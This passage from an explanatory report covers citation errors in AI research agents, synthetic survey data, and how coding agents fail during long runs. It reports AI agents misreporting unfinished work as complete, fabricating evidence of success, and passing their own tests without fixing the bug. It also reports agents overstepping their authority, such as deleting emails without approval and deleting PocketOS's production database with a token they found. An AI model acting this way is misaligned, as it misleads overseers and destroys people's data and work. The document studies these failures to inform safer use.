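| The source does not exist | The report cites a tourist-board survey that nobody carried out | Open the link and search for the title |
| The source is real but does not support the claim | The survey gives growth for the whole region, not the town | Read the relevant passage |
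| The source is outdated or weak | A rival's price comes from an old blog post | Check the date and the author |
| The agent missed a source | A 200-room hotel has permission to open nearby | Search separately or ask someone who knows the town |
| The facts are right but the conclusion is wrong | Rivals charge 10% less, so the agent recommends a cut, but only the client's price includes breakfast | Rework the reasoning |

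A reviewer can find the first three faults by checking the citations, but not a missing source. This check also can't reveal the breakfast mistake, because every price in the report may match its source.

### Why a real source can hide an error

Software can find most invented web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and agents and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no archived copy, so those addresses probably never existed. The rate was 3.5% for OpenAI's research agent and 13.3% for Google's, which ran on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

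Rao and colleagues then let three models check their own links with a small free program. Dead links fell below 1% for all three. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits, so a person would have to open those.

A link checker will pass a citation to a real page even if the page doesn't support the claim. A hurried reviewer may pass it too, because the page opens, its title fits the subject, and the error may be a single date or number far down the text. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, includes a report that gives February 2024 as the date the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon. The report links to the regulator's own case page, which gives the date as 3 November. In the same test, reviewers could not verify 10% to 20% of claims from their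 citations.

Another report in that test gave the correct price for a company takeover but cited a page that had never existed. A reviewer would notice the dead link at once, although the claim itself would not harm the client. A false claim that cites a real page is more dangerous, and its citation looks more convincing.

Partial support is also common. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations that three models had attached to answers about biomedical research. It found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. These figures come from one model's judgments. A second model put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%, so the exact split depends on which model judges the citations.

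### What the tests measured

Onweller and colleagues, who work at PwC in the US, gave 14 models research questions and a web search tool. Software extracted every claim with its citation and fetched the cited page. A model then judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of these judgments to calibrate it. The table shows five of the 14 models.

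| Model | Links that work | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column may be too harsh. The software treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, which the model may not have intended. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. Even so, the difference between the columns is large. Newer models were not always better, since Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5.

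When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when combining many pages, so a long list of sources is no reason to check a report less carefully.

Hirsch and colleagues tested three systems, which had adequate citations for 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the claims that needed them. GPT-5 mini judged the citations, and it agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. The weakest system often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source.

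A claim can be true even if the report's citations don't support it. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) used an agent to look for evidence beyond those citations. It rated 76.2% of the statements by OpenAI's research agent as correct, 60.7% of those by Anthropic's and 58.9% of those by Perplexity's. An average OpenAI report contained 46 statements, of which about 35 were right, 3 were wrong and 8 were impossible to verify. A client could probably accept most of the unverifiable statements, but one of the wrong ones might be about something important, such as a rival's price.

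The test closest to an agency's paid work is in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), which gave agents 70 management consulting tasks with two to four input files each. Former consultants from large firms graded the reports. They accepted 11 of the 70 from OpenAI's o3 research agent, and 9 each from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The tasks contained deliberate traps, such as a footnote that contradicted the main text or figures that needed a weighted average. An agency with clean data might therefore do better than 13% to 16%. But clients' files often contain similar problems, and an agent that misses one can produce a wrong recommendation from real sources. Epoch AI's staff also found that newer agents' research reports fell short of what they would accept from an employee.

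Newer systems may cite more accurately, and none of the citation figures above covers Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from November, tested nine systems on 40 tasks. GPT-6 in ChatGPT's research mode scored 93 out of 100 for responsiveness, which measures whether a report covers what the user asked. A model did the scoring, and its choice of the better report matched people's in 69 of 80 comparisons. A report that scores high on responsiveness can still be wrong on the point that matters most to the client.

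### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The 237-page report came out on 4 July 2025.

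Deloitte's report cited three academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, as Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem and alerted journalists. Accounting Times reports that he found more than a dozen fabricated items attributed to his colleagues.

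The department put a corrected version online in October. Deloitte had removed more than a dozen false references and footnotes and disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. The department told Fortune (2025) that Deloitte had confirmed some footnotes and references were incorrect. In an email to Australia's finance department, Deloitte admitted that its use of generative AI tools "had resulted in inaccurate outputs" in the citations, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*.

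A department spokesperson told CFO Dive that Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract. Some outlets report much larger refunds, such as the $290,000 in iAfrica, but the spokesperson's figure comes from the client that received the money.

Deloitte's admission mentions generative AI tools, not an autonomous agent, so the case is mainly evidence of poor checking. Discovering the errors also depended on luck, because Rudge knew the field well enough to recognise that his colleagues had not written the cited works. If the report had cited their real papers and misstated the findings, he would have had to read or remember each paper to notice. In November 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described a similar case in Canada, where a Deloitte healthcare report for a provincial government cited fake studies under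 real researchers' names.

### PwC's footnotes in 2026

In a case from July 2026, GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, found the less visible fault in four reports that PwC Middle East had published over two years. Many footnotes linked to real pages that did not contain the evidence they were cited for, according to The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). The Financial Times verified the findings. PwC researchers in the US had measured the same fault in research agents two months earlier.

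One PwC report cited a teenage blogger with 280 followers for a "real world success story" about AI agents at the bank JPMorgan. News outlets had first reported that project in 2017, years before such agents existed. The blog post was real and on the subject, so a link checker would have passed it. The link in another footnote ended in a tag that ChatGPT adds. PwC said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations", but did not explain how the errors got in.

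These were marketing reports that no client had paid for. So was a report on loyalty programmes that EY withdrew in May, according to The Indian Express's *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*. TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI* reports that GPTZero also found that only 5 of the 45 citations in a KPMG report on AI agents pointed accurately to real sources. GPTZero profits from concern about AI text and chose which reports to examine, so its findings cannot show how common the problem is.

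### Why ten random checks are too few

Suppose the hotel's report contains 60 claims, of which 3 are wrong, and a reviewer checks 10 at random. The chance that all 10 are correct is

(50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.57.

The reviewer therefore finds at least one error only about 43% of the time, even if they never misjudge a claim. They would have to check 38 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Their chance of finding all three would still be only about 25%.

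Finding no errors in a sample is also weak evidence that the rest of the report is correct. If 14 of the 60 claims were wrong, a random check of ten would still miss all 14 about one time in twenty.

The reviewer can do better by checking the claims that the decision depends on. Suppose the advice to cut prices depends on 8 of the 60 claims, such as the main rivals' midweek prices and the hotel's cost per occupied room. If one of those 8 is wrong, a random check of 10 claims has a one-in-six chance of including it. Checking all 8 takes less work and will catch the error unless the reviewer misjudges that claim.

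Costs lead to the same rule. If a claim is wrong with probability e, an error in it would cost L, and a check costs c, the check is worthwhile when

eL > c.

In this example e is 0.05. If a check takes six minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour, it costs $6 and pays for itself whenever an error would cost more than $120. A wrong price may cost nothing in a table of background facts but could cost thousands if a season's discounts are based on it, so the agency should check every claim on which the client's decision depends. To find those claims, the reviewer can ask of each claim in the report whether the advice would change if it were false.

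Checking all 60 claims would take six hours, while the 8 decisive ones take 48 minutes. Checking a few of the others at random is still useful, because finding an error is a reason to check more. If a source is unreliable, the reviewer should check every other claim that depends on it.

The reviewer can also be wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the others. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims were faulty, so the specialists misjudged at least 24% of the faulty ones, even if they also misjudged every sound one.

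Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they instead judged disputes between existing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable agents. An agency can do something similar by having a second agent find the exact passage that supports or contradicts each decisive claim. A person then opens the page, confirms that the passage is there, and compares it with the claim, checking that the surrounding text doesn't change its meaning.

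### Market research, competitor reviews and search audits

In an early 2026 survey by the UK's Management Consultancies Association, 76% of member firms said they use AI for research and information gathering, according to Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*. That figure covers all AI tools, not just agents.

Two sound market research reports can lead a client to different decisions. Wu and colleagues give the example of two reports on Japan's market for elderly consumers up to 2050. One estimates total demand and tests how much the forecast depends on assumptions about income. The other divides older people into groups, such as active retirees and those who need care at home, and looks for business opportunities in each. A company choosing a product needs the second report more, even if every number in both is right. The agency should therefore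 establish what the client needs to decide before the agent starts.

Competitor reviews depend on facts that change quickly. A hotel's price varies by date, room and cancellation terms, so a link to the booking site proves little a week later. The agent should save a dated copy of each page it uses and record the search settings. If a rival's site blocks automated visitors, the report should list what the agent couldn't check, so that the client doesn't assume that something missing from the report doesn't exist.

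A search audit reviews how well a website appears in search engines. None of the tests above measured agents on this task, so the error rates they found may not apply. A script can check some of an audit's findings directly, such as an agent's report that 40 pages have no title. A claim that the missing titles caused a fall in bookings is much harder to check, because the fall may have started before the titles disappeared.

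### Survey answers from simulated customers

Some agencies also use models in place of survey respondents. They give a model a persona, such as a 45-year-old parent who travels twice a year, and ask it to answer as that person would. Thousands of such answers make up a synthetic sample. The practice is common enough that Esomar, a market research association, has published guidance for buyers, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026).

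Synthetic samples can come close to real surveys on overall results. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3 received the backgrounds of real participants in a US election survey. Its answers correlated with the human results at 0.90 to 0.94. In a laptop study, however, GPT-3.5's estimates of what buyers would pay for more storage and memory were only 64% to 90% of the human figures. If the hotel's guests would really pay $50 for a late checkout, errors of that size would put the estimate between $32 and $45. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better or fail differently.

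Synthetic data that matches the overall human results can still be unreliable in other ways. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) describes studies in which synthetic answers matched the overall spread of human answers more closely but still predicted individuals poorly. Synthetic data also showed statistically significant links between measures where the human data did not. An agency might therefore tell the hotel that friendlier staff lead to repeat bookings because they build trust, when a survey of real guests would not have supported this.

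A larger synthetic sample doesn't solve the problem. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen real guests has a margin of error of about three percentage points. For 1,000 simulated guests, the same calculation measures how much the model's answers vary, but not how much they differ from real guests' answers. Generating 100,000 answers would make the margin tiny without bringing the answers any closer to those of real guests.

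*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers must test synthetic data for each method and use. An agency can reasonably use simulated guests to find confusing questions before a real survey, because a bad suggestion does little harm. Before using them to set a price, the agency should ask a few hundred of the hotel's actual guests the same questions and compare the answers, including within the groups that matter to the decision. It should also tell the client which answers came from people.

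## How do agents go wrong during long runs?

Coding agents most often go wrong by breaking a developer's explicit rule, misreading a request or reporting unfinished work as done. In runs that fail, the decisive mistake usually comes early, and the agent builds on it for many steps before any error appears. Most of the mistakes that developers catch do no more than waste their time and reduce their trust in the agent, but there is much less evidence about runs that nobody watches.

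### What developers objected to in 20,574 sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed 20,574 logged sessions from 1,639 repositories. About three in five took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line. Most of the logs came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories, and date from September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 came from Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat collection.

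The researchers counted an episode as a failure only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected. GPT-5.4 read the sessions and proposed 29,896 episodes, then checked them against the conversations and dropped almost half, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The model also labelled each episode's form, cause, damage and resolution. On 100 episodes that people also labelled, its labels matched theirs 82% of the time on average.

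The table shows the seven forms of failure. About 30% of episodes have more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All | Editor | Command line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit rule | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% | The developer wanted a minimal change to one database column, and the agent built a full migration workflow |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% | The developer wanted numbered pages, and the agent built endless scrolling |
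| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% | The agent reported 10 of 10 tasks complete, and the feature then failed because a database column was missing |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% | A new test expected the year 1961 where the program gave 1936 |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% | The agent blamed an outdated configuration for errors in the project's own files |
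| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% | The developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format |
| Ran a command wrongly | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% | The agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's command line did not accept |

Many of the broken rules concern how the agent should work, such as a request to mark tasks as done only after the developer approves them. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of these episodes to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. They used that label when no more specific cause fitted, so the label describes the problem more than it explains it.

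In 44% of the cases where an agent misread a request, the developer had left out something important, so a fuller brief might have prevented the mistake. An agent's inaccurate reports on its own work are particularly harmful in long runs, because a developer who returns after three hours relies on the report to decide what to check.

### Eleven cases that were hard to reverse

In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that the developer could easily reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those, the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation or by deleting the developer's uncommitted work. Nine of the 11 affected the wider project or outside systems.

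The count of 11 is rough. GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched those of the human annotators in only 64% of the 100 test episodes, and two people working separately agreed on just 71%. At a rate of 0.07%, a sample of 100 would probably contain no hard-to-reverse cases, so the test can't measure how many GPT-5.4 missed. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the share of such cases stayed below 2%, which is consistent with a rate many times higher than 0.07%. Severe damage seems rare when a developer is present, but one case can do more damage than thousands of minor ones, as the account of PocketOS in the next section illustrates.

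Tang and colleagues also report on the 1,504 episodes whose resolution appears in the logs. In 1,376 of these (91%), the developer had to explicitly correct the agent before it fixed the problem. In 83 the developer took over, and in 45 the agent corrected itself. The logs do not show how the other 14,614 episodes ended.

The 91% figure is also largely a result of the study's method. The study left out any mistake that an agent fixed before the developer complained, so it could hardly have found much self-correction. Other evidence shows that agents often recover from their own errors.

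### Editors, the command line and the trend

Developers objected more often in editors (0.132 episodes per message) than on the command line (0.051). But when command-line agents caused damage, it was more often outside the code, affecting the wider project in 31% of cases and outside systems in 8%, compared with 13% and 2% in editors. An agent can damage the wider project by, for example, putting the wrong page on a live site. Tang and colleagues suggest that command-line agents have a wider reach because they deploy software and call outside services.

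The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the command line itself may not cause the differences. But the main contrasts hold within the SpecStory data alone, where agents broke explicit rules in 45% of command-line episodes and 32% of editor episodes.

Episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken rules and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes, while the shares of faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach shrank. Because episodes became less frequent overall, the growing share of broken rules doesn't mean that agents broke more rules per message. The evidence is weaker for inaccurate self-reports, whose share rose significantly in the combined data but not within either group. The shift towards command-line work may therefore explain part of that rise.

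All these figures come from developers who chose to make their logs public. The median session contained only three developer messages in an editor and five on the command line. The data don't show when developers repaired the agent's code without telling it, and nobody is there to object when an agent works overnight. Studying unattended runs requires a record of each action and an independent test of the result.

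### A decisive mistake by step seven

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks, using seven models in three harnesses. Of these, 1,184 runs failed the automatic tests. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on where each failed run had gone wrong, and two people then read the run's full record and decided the final labels.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, but the decisive error, the one that led to the failure, came at a median of step 7. By about step 12, half of the failed runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. One run, in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a project's repository, went like this:

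1. At step 2, the agent tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing an error.
2. The agent took the silence as success. By step 6, it had started to build the site in the wrong folder.
3. For the next 16 steps it wrote page after page, and nothing went visibly wrong.
4. At step 23, it tried to save the finished site to the repository, and the system replied that the folder was not a repository.

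Each step would have made sense in the right folder. A reviewer who looked only at step 15 would have seen a reasonable page. Listing the folder's contents at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

In most failed runs (58%), the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The largest group of these, 31% of all failed runs, began with an unverified assumption, as in the website example. The agent lacked the necessary knowledge or ability in 33% of failed runs, and something in the environment blocked it in 9%.

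Using a second model to monitor the agent did not solve the problem. An agent that neglects a requirement can look competent to a monitor that doesn't know about the requirement. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the early part of a run and asked whether the run was already past recovery. It caught 18% of unrecoverable runs when it knew only the task's name, and 29% when it also had the task's requirements.

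The timings need some caution because the annotators marked the decisive error in hindsight, and "past recovery" only means that the agent did not recover. The models date mostly from 2025, and the best combination of model and harness passed 45% of its tasks.

Newer agents also tend to miss their earlier errors, however. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested agents on features built in stages, each depending on the last. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. Claude Opus 5.5 used about 15% of its tool calls for testing, regardless of whether the previous stage had failed.

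### Parts of the system the agent misses

An agent can also fail by making a correct change in too few places. Suppose a hotel extends its free cancellation period from 24 to 48 hours. The agent updates the booking page but not the refund code, the confirmation email or the screen that reception staff use. Guests then see the new rule when they book, but their refunds still follow the old one. An agent can easily assume that a rule appears in only one place when the system is too large for it to read in full.

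*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 large changes to 29 established software systems, which averaged 2.4 million lines of code. For each change, the agent received a written proposal of about 5,000 words that described what the change should do but not every file it affected. The human developers had edited an average of 65 files per change. The best of the 28 combinations of model and harness completed 14% of the tasks, and the median completed 2%.

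The researchers divided the blame for each failed task among the faults they detected. The largest share went to missing context from other parts of the system, which added up to about 30 failed tasks per agent. Agents opened between 46% and 86% of the existing files that the human developers had changed, but all but one edited only 37% to 65% of them. The method compares an agent's edits with one human solution, so it may sometimes attribute a failure to missing files when the agent took a different approach and failed for another reason.

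A second experiment supports the diagnosis. Peng and colleagues gave three agents a list of files and a description of the interfaces, both derived from the human solution. With this help, Opus 5 in Claude Code completed 34% of the tasks, up from 14%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex completed 25%, up from 3%. Even the strongest agent still failed about two-thirds of the tasks. An agency working on a website with one experienced maintainer could get some of the same benefit by asking that person which parts a change will affect.

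Many failed runs also lacked a proper check. For all 28 agents, the most common verification fault was having no recognisable test of the change in the record. In other runs, agents tested their work, edited it again and submitted it without retesting. Software rules identified these faults and may have missed unusual checks. Overall, the failures were blamed less on verification than on finding and editing the right code.

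### How a rule disappears from the summary

Compaction, which summarises a run's history, can introduce errors even when the agent has followed its instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example involving email.

1. The user asks the agent to suggest emails to delete and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to". The agent makes suggestions and waits.
2. The harness compacts the conversation. The summary describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and omits the condition.
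3. The user asks the agent to continue.
4. The agent deletes ten emails without approval.

At step 4, the agent follows the only version of the request still in its context. Asking it afterwards whether it obeyed its instructions would not reveal the error, because the rule is missing from that version.

Summaries of an agent's history lose some kinds of instruction more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested five ways of compacting that history with three leading models. On one programming test, the first summary dropped about a third of the rules against cheating, and later summaries dropped more. In real sessions from SWE-chat, summaries lost instructions about how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

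An agent can often recover a lost product description from the half-built code on disk, but not a rule such as "don't contact the client's customers", which leaves no trace in the code. The standing instruction file described earlier can preserve such rules. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes a related remedy, using separate software to extract them and store them apart from the summary.

Delaying compaction can also cause errors, because it lets the context keep growing. *Slipstream* (2026) cites research in which models became less accurate as their context grew, even though all the relevant information was still there. An agent can therefore stop following a rule from the start of a long run while the rule is still in its context.

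It isn't clear how often compaction causes agents to break rules. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of their episodes to lost context. But many of their sessions were short, and a chat log may not show what a summary left out. The share could be considerably higher in runs that last for hours and are summarized several times.

### A goal read as permission

An agent can wrongly treat a goal as permission for every action that would achieve it. Suppose a hotel wants its summer offer online by Friday, and an employee gives the agent that goal. By Thursday night the page is on staging and only needs to be published. The agent has the password, and its prompt doesn't forbid publishing. It publishes the page, although the hotel has not confirmed the price.

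*Loop Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's account of running coding agents, calls this "authority drift". Its examples include agents that took a broad objective as permission to change another worker's code or touch production. It lists recurring problems but does not measure how often they occurred. Tang and colleagues report overreach in 10.2% of episodes and describe two common patterns. An agent may treat a question as a request to change something, as with the landscape slide, or treat a narrow task as permission to make wider changes.

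In one of the 11 hard-to-reverse cases, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent edited the configuration of the cloud service that stored their accounts, which made the service replace the whole store. According to the developer, this destroyed the existing users' data. The agent's later changes would have deleted the store again. Replacing the store was, for the agent, a means of changing the login. The developer never intended to put the accounts at risk, but may not have thought it necessary to write that down.

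### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent needs a signal that it can stop, such as a passing test. If the test covers less than the task, the agent may stop before the task is done. Suppose a hotel's website sometimes sells the same room twice. The agent writes a test in which two guests click "book" at the same moment, then makes it pass by disabling the button for the second guest. The database still accepts two bookings for the same room, so reception staff can sell it by phone while a guest is booking it online.

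*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) found this pattern in real bug reports. The study examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on 500 bugs in Python software. Twelve of the bugs needed only a small fix in one file, yet no agent solved them. The strongest agents found the right file in all 12 cases, but in 10 they misjudged where to make the fix or how broad it should be, often treating a symptom instead of the cause. In one case, a chart's resolution doubled every time a user saved and reopened it. The agent tried to prevent the doubling in four display files, but the solution was to save the original value. The agents' fixes ran and passed their own tests.

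Having the agent write more tests may not help if it bases them on the same misunderstanding as its code. In *FeatureArc*, 45% of stages failed the hidden tests even when the agent's tests aimed at every stated requirement. In 62% of those failures, the agent had also failed an earlier stage without noticing.

More time may not help either. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents extended their own code step by step, and only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. Agents typically considered the work complete and stopped once their own tests or the public ones passed. Failed and successful sessions by the same model on the same step took about the same time.

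Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that read the code before their first edit, and spent more of the run checking their work, fixed more bugs. Stronger models tended to do both, so these habits may be a sign of ability as well as a cause of success. However, one agent fixed 78% of the bugs with almost no testing.

### Partial work reported as finished

An agent can send a wrong report without inventing anything, by treating an accepted request as a completed one. Suppose it asks a hosting service to publish a hotel's new site, and the service replies with code 200, which means it has accepted the request. The agent reports that the site is live. Two minutes later the publication fails, and guests still see the old prices. *Loop Engineering* lists this mistake as a recurring problem.

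Sometimes the agent has seen evidence that contradicts its report. *Multi-step SWE* found many failures in which the session contained signs of the defect, but the agent explained them away or stopped anyway. In Tang's study, 28% of the inaccurate self-reports also involved a broken rule. In these cases, the agent said it had met one of the developer's conditions when the log showed it had not.

Fabrication is a more serious problem. Zhao and colleagues found that agents invented evidence to support a claim of success in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover, so it was usually a response to failure rather than the cause. The timing makes little difference to the client, because the false report arrives when somebody most needs to know that the work has failed.

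Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after recovery became impossible. Agents that kept going usually wasted effort. Attempts to repair the wrong problem took up 39% of the steps after that point, with a median of 21 steps per run. An agency pays for those steps, and the repairs can look like diligent work in the record.

A second agent is a weak check on the first agent's report if it starts from the same beliefs. *Loop Engineering* warns that a reviewer with the builder's context may repeat the builder's conclusion. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that agents asked to review work "barely tell right from wrong". The reviewing agents in the Bun rewrite did better, but they didn't see the first agent's reasoning and had the old code for comparison.

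### What 99% reliability per step adds up to

People often explain the failure of long runs with a formula. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, the probability that all n steps are right is

pⁿ.

At 99% reliability, 100 steps all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The table shows how quickly the result changes.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
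|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

The formula is a useful reminder that a rate that sounds excellent for one step can be poor for a whole run. Its forecasts are often wrong, though, because it assumes that a single error ruins the run and that errors are unrelated.

Real agents repair many of their errors. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one. If the agent makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes

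(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps (e) and 80% of those mistakes are corrected (r), a 100-step run succeeds about 82% of the time, compared with 37% when the agent makes mistakes at the same rate but none are corrected.

Whether an agent repairs an error depends on whether it notices and responds to it. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but agents responded to at least one signal before the point of no recovery in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, so a long repair is a reason to doubt the agent's diagnosis.

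Hidden errors break the assumption of independence in a different way, because one false belief can make a whole block of steps wrong. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong on average, but the errors come in blocks of 20. A run of 100 steps still contains one wrong step on average, but about 95% of runs have no errors and the other 5% have 20 each. The simple formula greatly overstates how many runs will fail and understates how much work is wrong in those that do.

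Correlated errors also make repeated checks less useful. If two independent checks each miss 20% of errors, together they miss 4%. But if the second check relies on the same false assumption as the first, they may still miss 20%. In the website example, an agent could have checked every page twice without noticing they were all in the wrong folder.

*Built on Broken Assumptions* tested agents on chains of twenty requests from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests one at a time completed only about half of the chains, and fewer than two in five without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. The chains failed mainly because the agents built on mistakes they had not noticed. Once somebody had verified an agent's code, it was nearly as good a base for further work as human code.

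The number of steps is a poor sign of trouble by itself. For every agent that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But harder bugs produce both longer runs and more failures. When the researchers compared different agents on the same bug, the successful runs were slightly longer (44 steps against 40). METR's time horizons avoid this problem because they are based on how long tasks take people.

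### How much applies to campaigns and research

There is little public research on advertising agents during long runs, so most of what is known about how they fail comes from coding agents. The failure rates do not transfer, so 38% of a campaign agent's failures will not necessarily be broken rules. The mechanisms of failure are more likely to transfer when they come from the loop and the harness, which all these agents share.

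Of the ways agents fail during long runs, losing instructions has the best evidence outside coding. The email example involved no programming, and *Lost in Context Compaction* also tested ordinary conversations and long research tasks. Harnesses that summarise at fixed intervals may erase information an agent still needs, according to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026). A campaign agent's summary might keep the goal of selling more rooms but drop the instruction "don't advertise the spa until it reopens".

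Agents probably find it harder to recover from mistakes outside coding. A broken program often produces an error message within seconds, whereas an advertising account accepts a badly chosen budget without showing an error. The sales figures that might reveal the mistake arrive days later and vary by chance. An agent managing advertising may therefore make no more errors than a coding agent but repair a smaller share of them.

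Campaigns also change while the agent is working. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks in which something changed partway through. All 17 systems scored zero when a tool or login session changed, and again when their evidence went out of date. Strict scoring may partly explain these uniform results, but changes partway through a task are routine in advertising. An agent may read a campaign's results at nine and act on them at noon, after a colleague has changed the budget.

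The reassuring figures on damage in Tang's study are the findings that apply least to other settings. Developers could reverse most of the damage because it was in code, and code repositories keep earlier versions. They were also present to object. When a campaign agent spends a client's money overnight, there is no earlier version to restore and nobody is present to object.

A research agent can finish its report without a false assumption ever causing an error. In the earlier hotel report, for example, every price could match its source even though only the client's price included breakfast. A coding agent working in the wrong folder, by contrast, gets an error when it tries to save its work.

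## What turns an agent's error into lost data, an outage or a leak?

An agent's error causes serious loss when the agent has access to something valuable, the system carries out its command at once, and nobody can reverse the result. In April 2026, an agent doing a minor job on a test system deleted a company's live database with one command. The model's output was wrong, but a delay before deletion or a recent backup held elsewhere would have limited the damage.

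### PocketOS, 24 to 26 April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Most of the sequence below comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted the day after the deletion. The account of the recovery comes from Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

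1. On a Friday afternoon, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. It found that a credential did not match.
2. The agent decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
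4. It sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.
5. The volume contained the production database. The backups that Crane could see were stored with it and disappeared too. His newest backup elsewhere was three months old.
6. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day rebuilding records from payment histories, calendars and emails.
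7. On Sunday, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got in touch with Crane. Both men say that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes.

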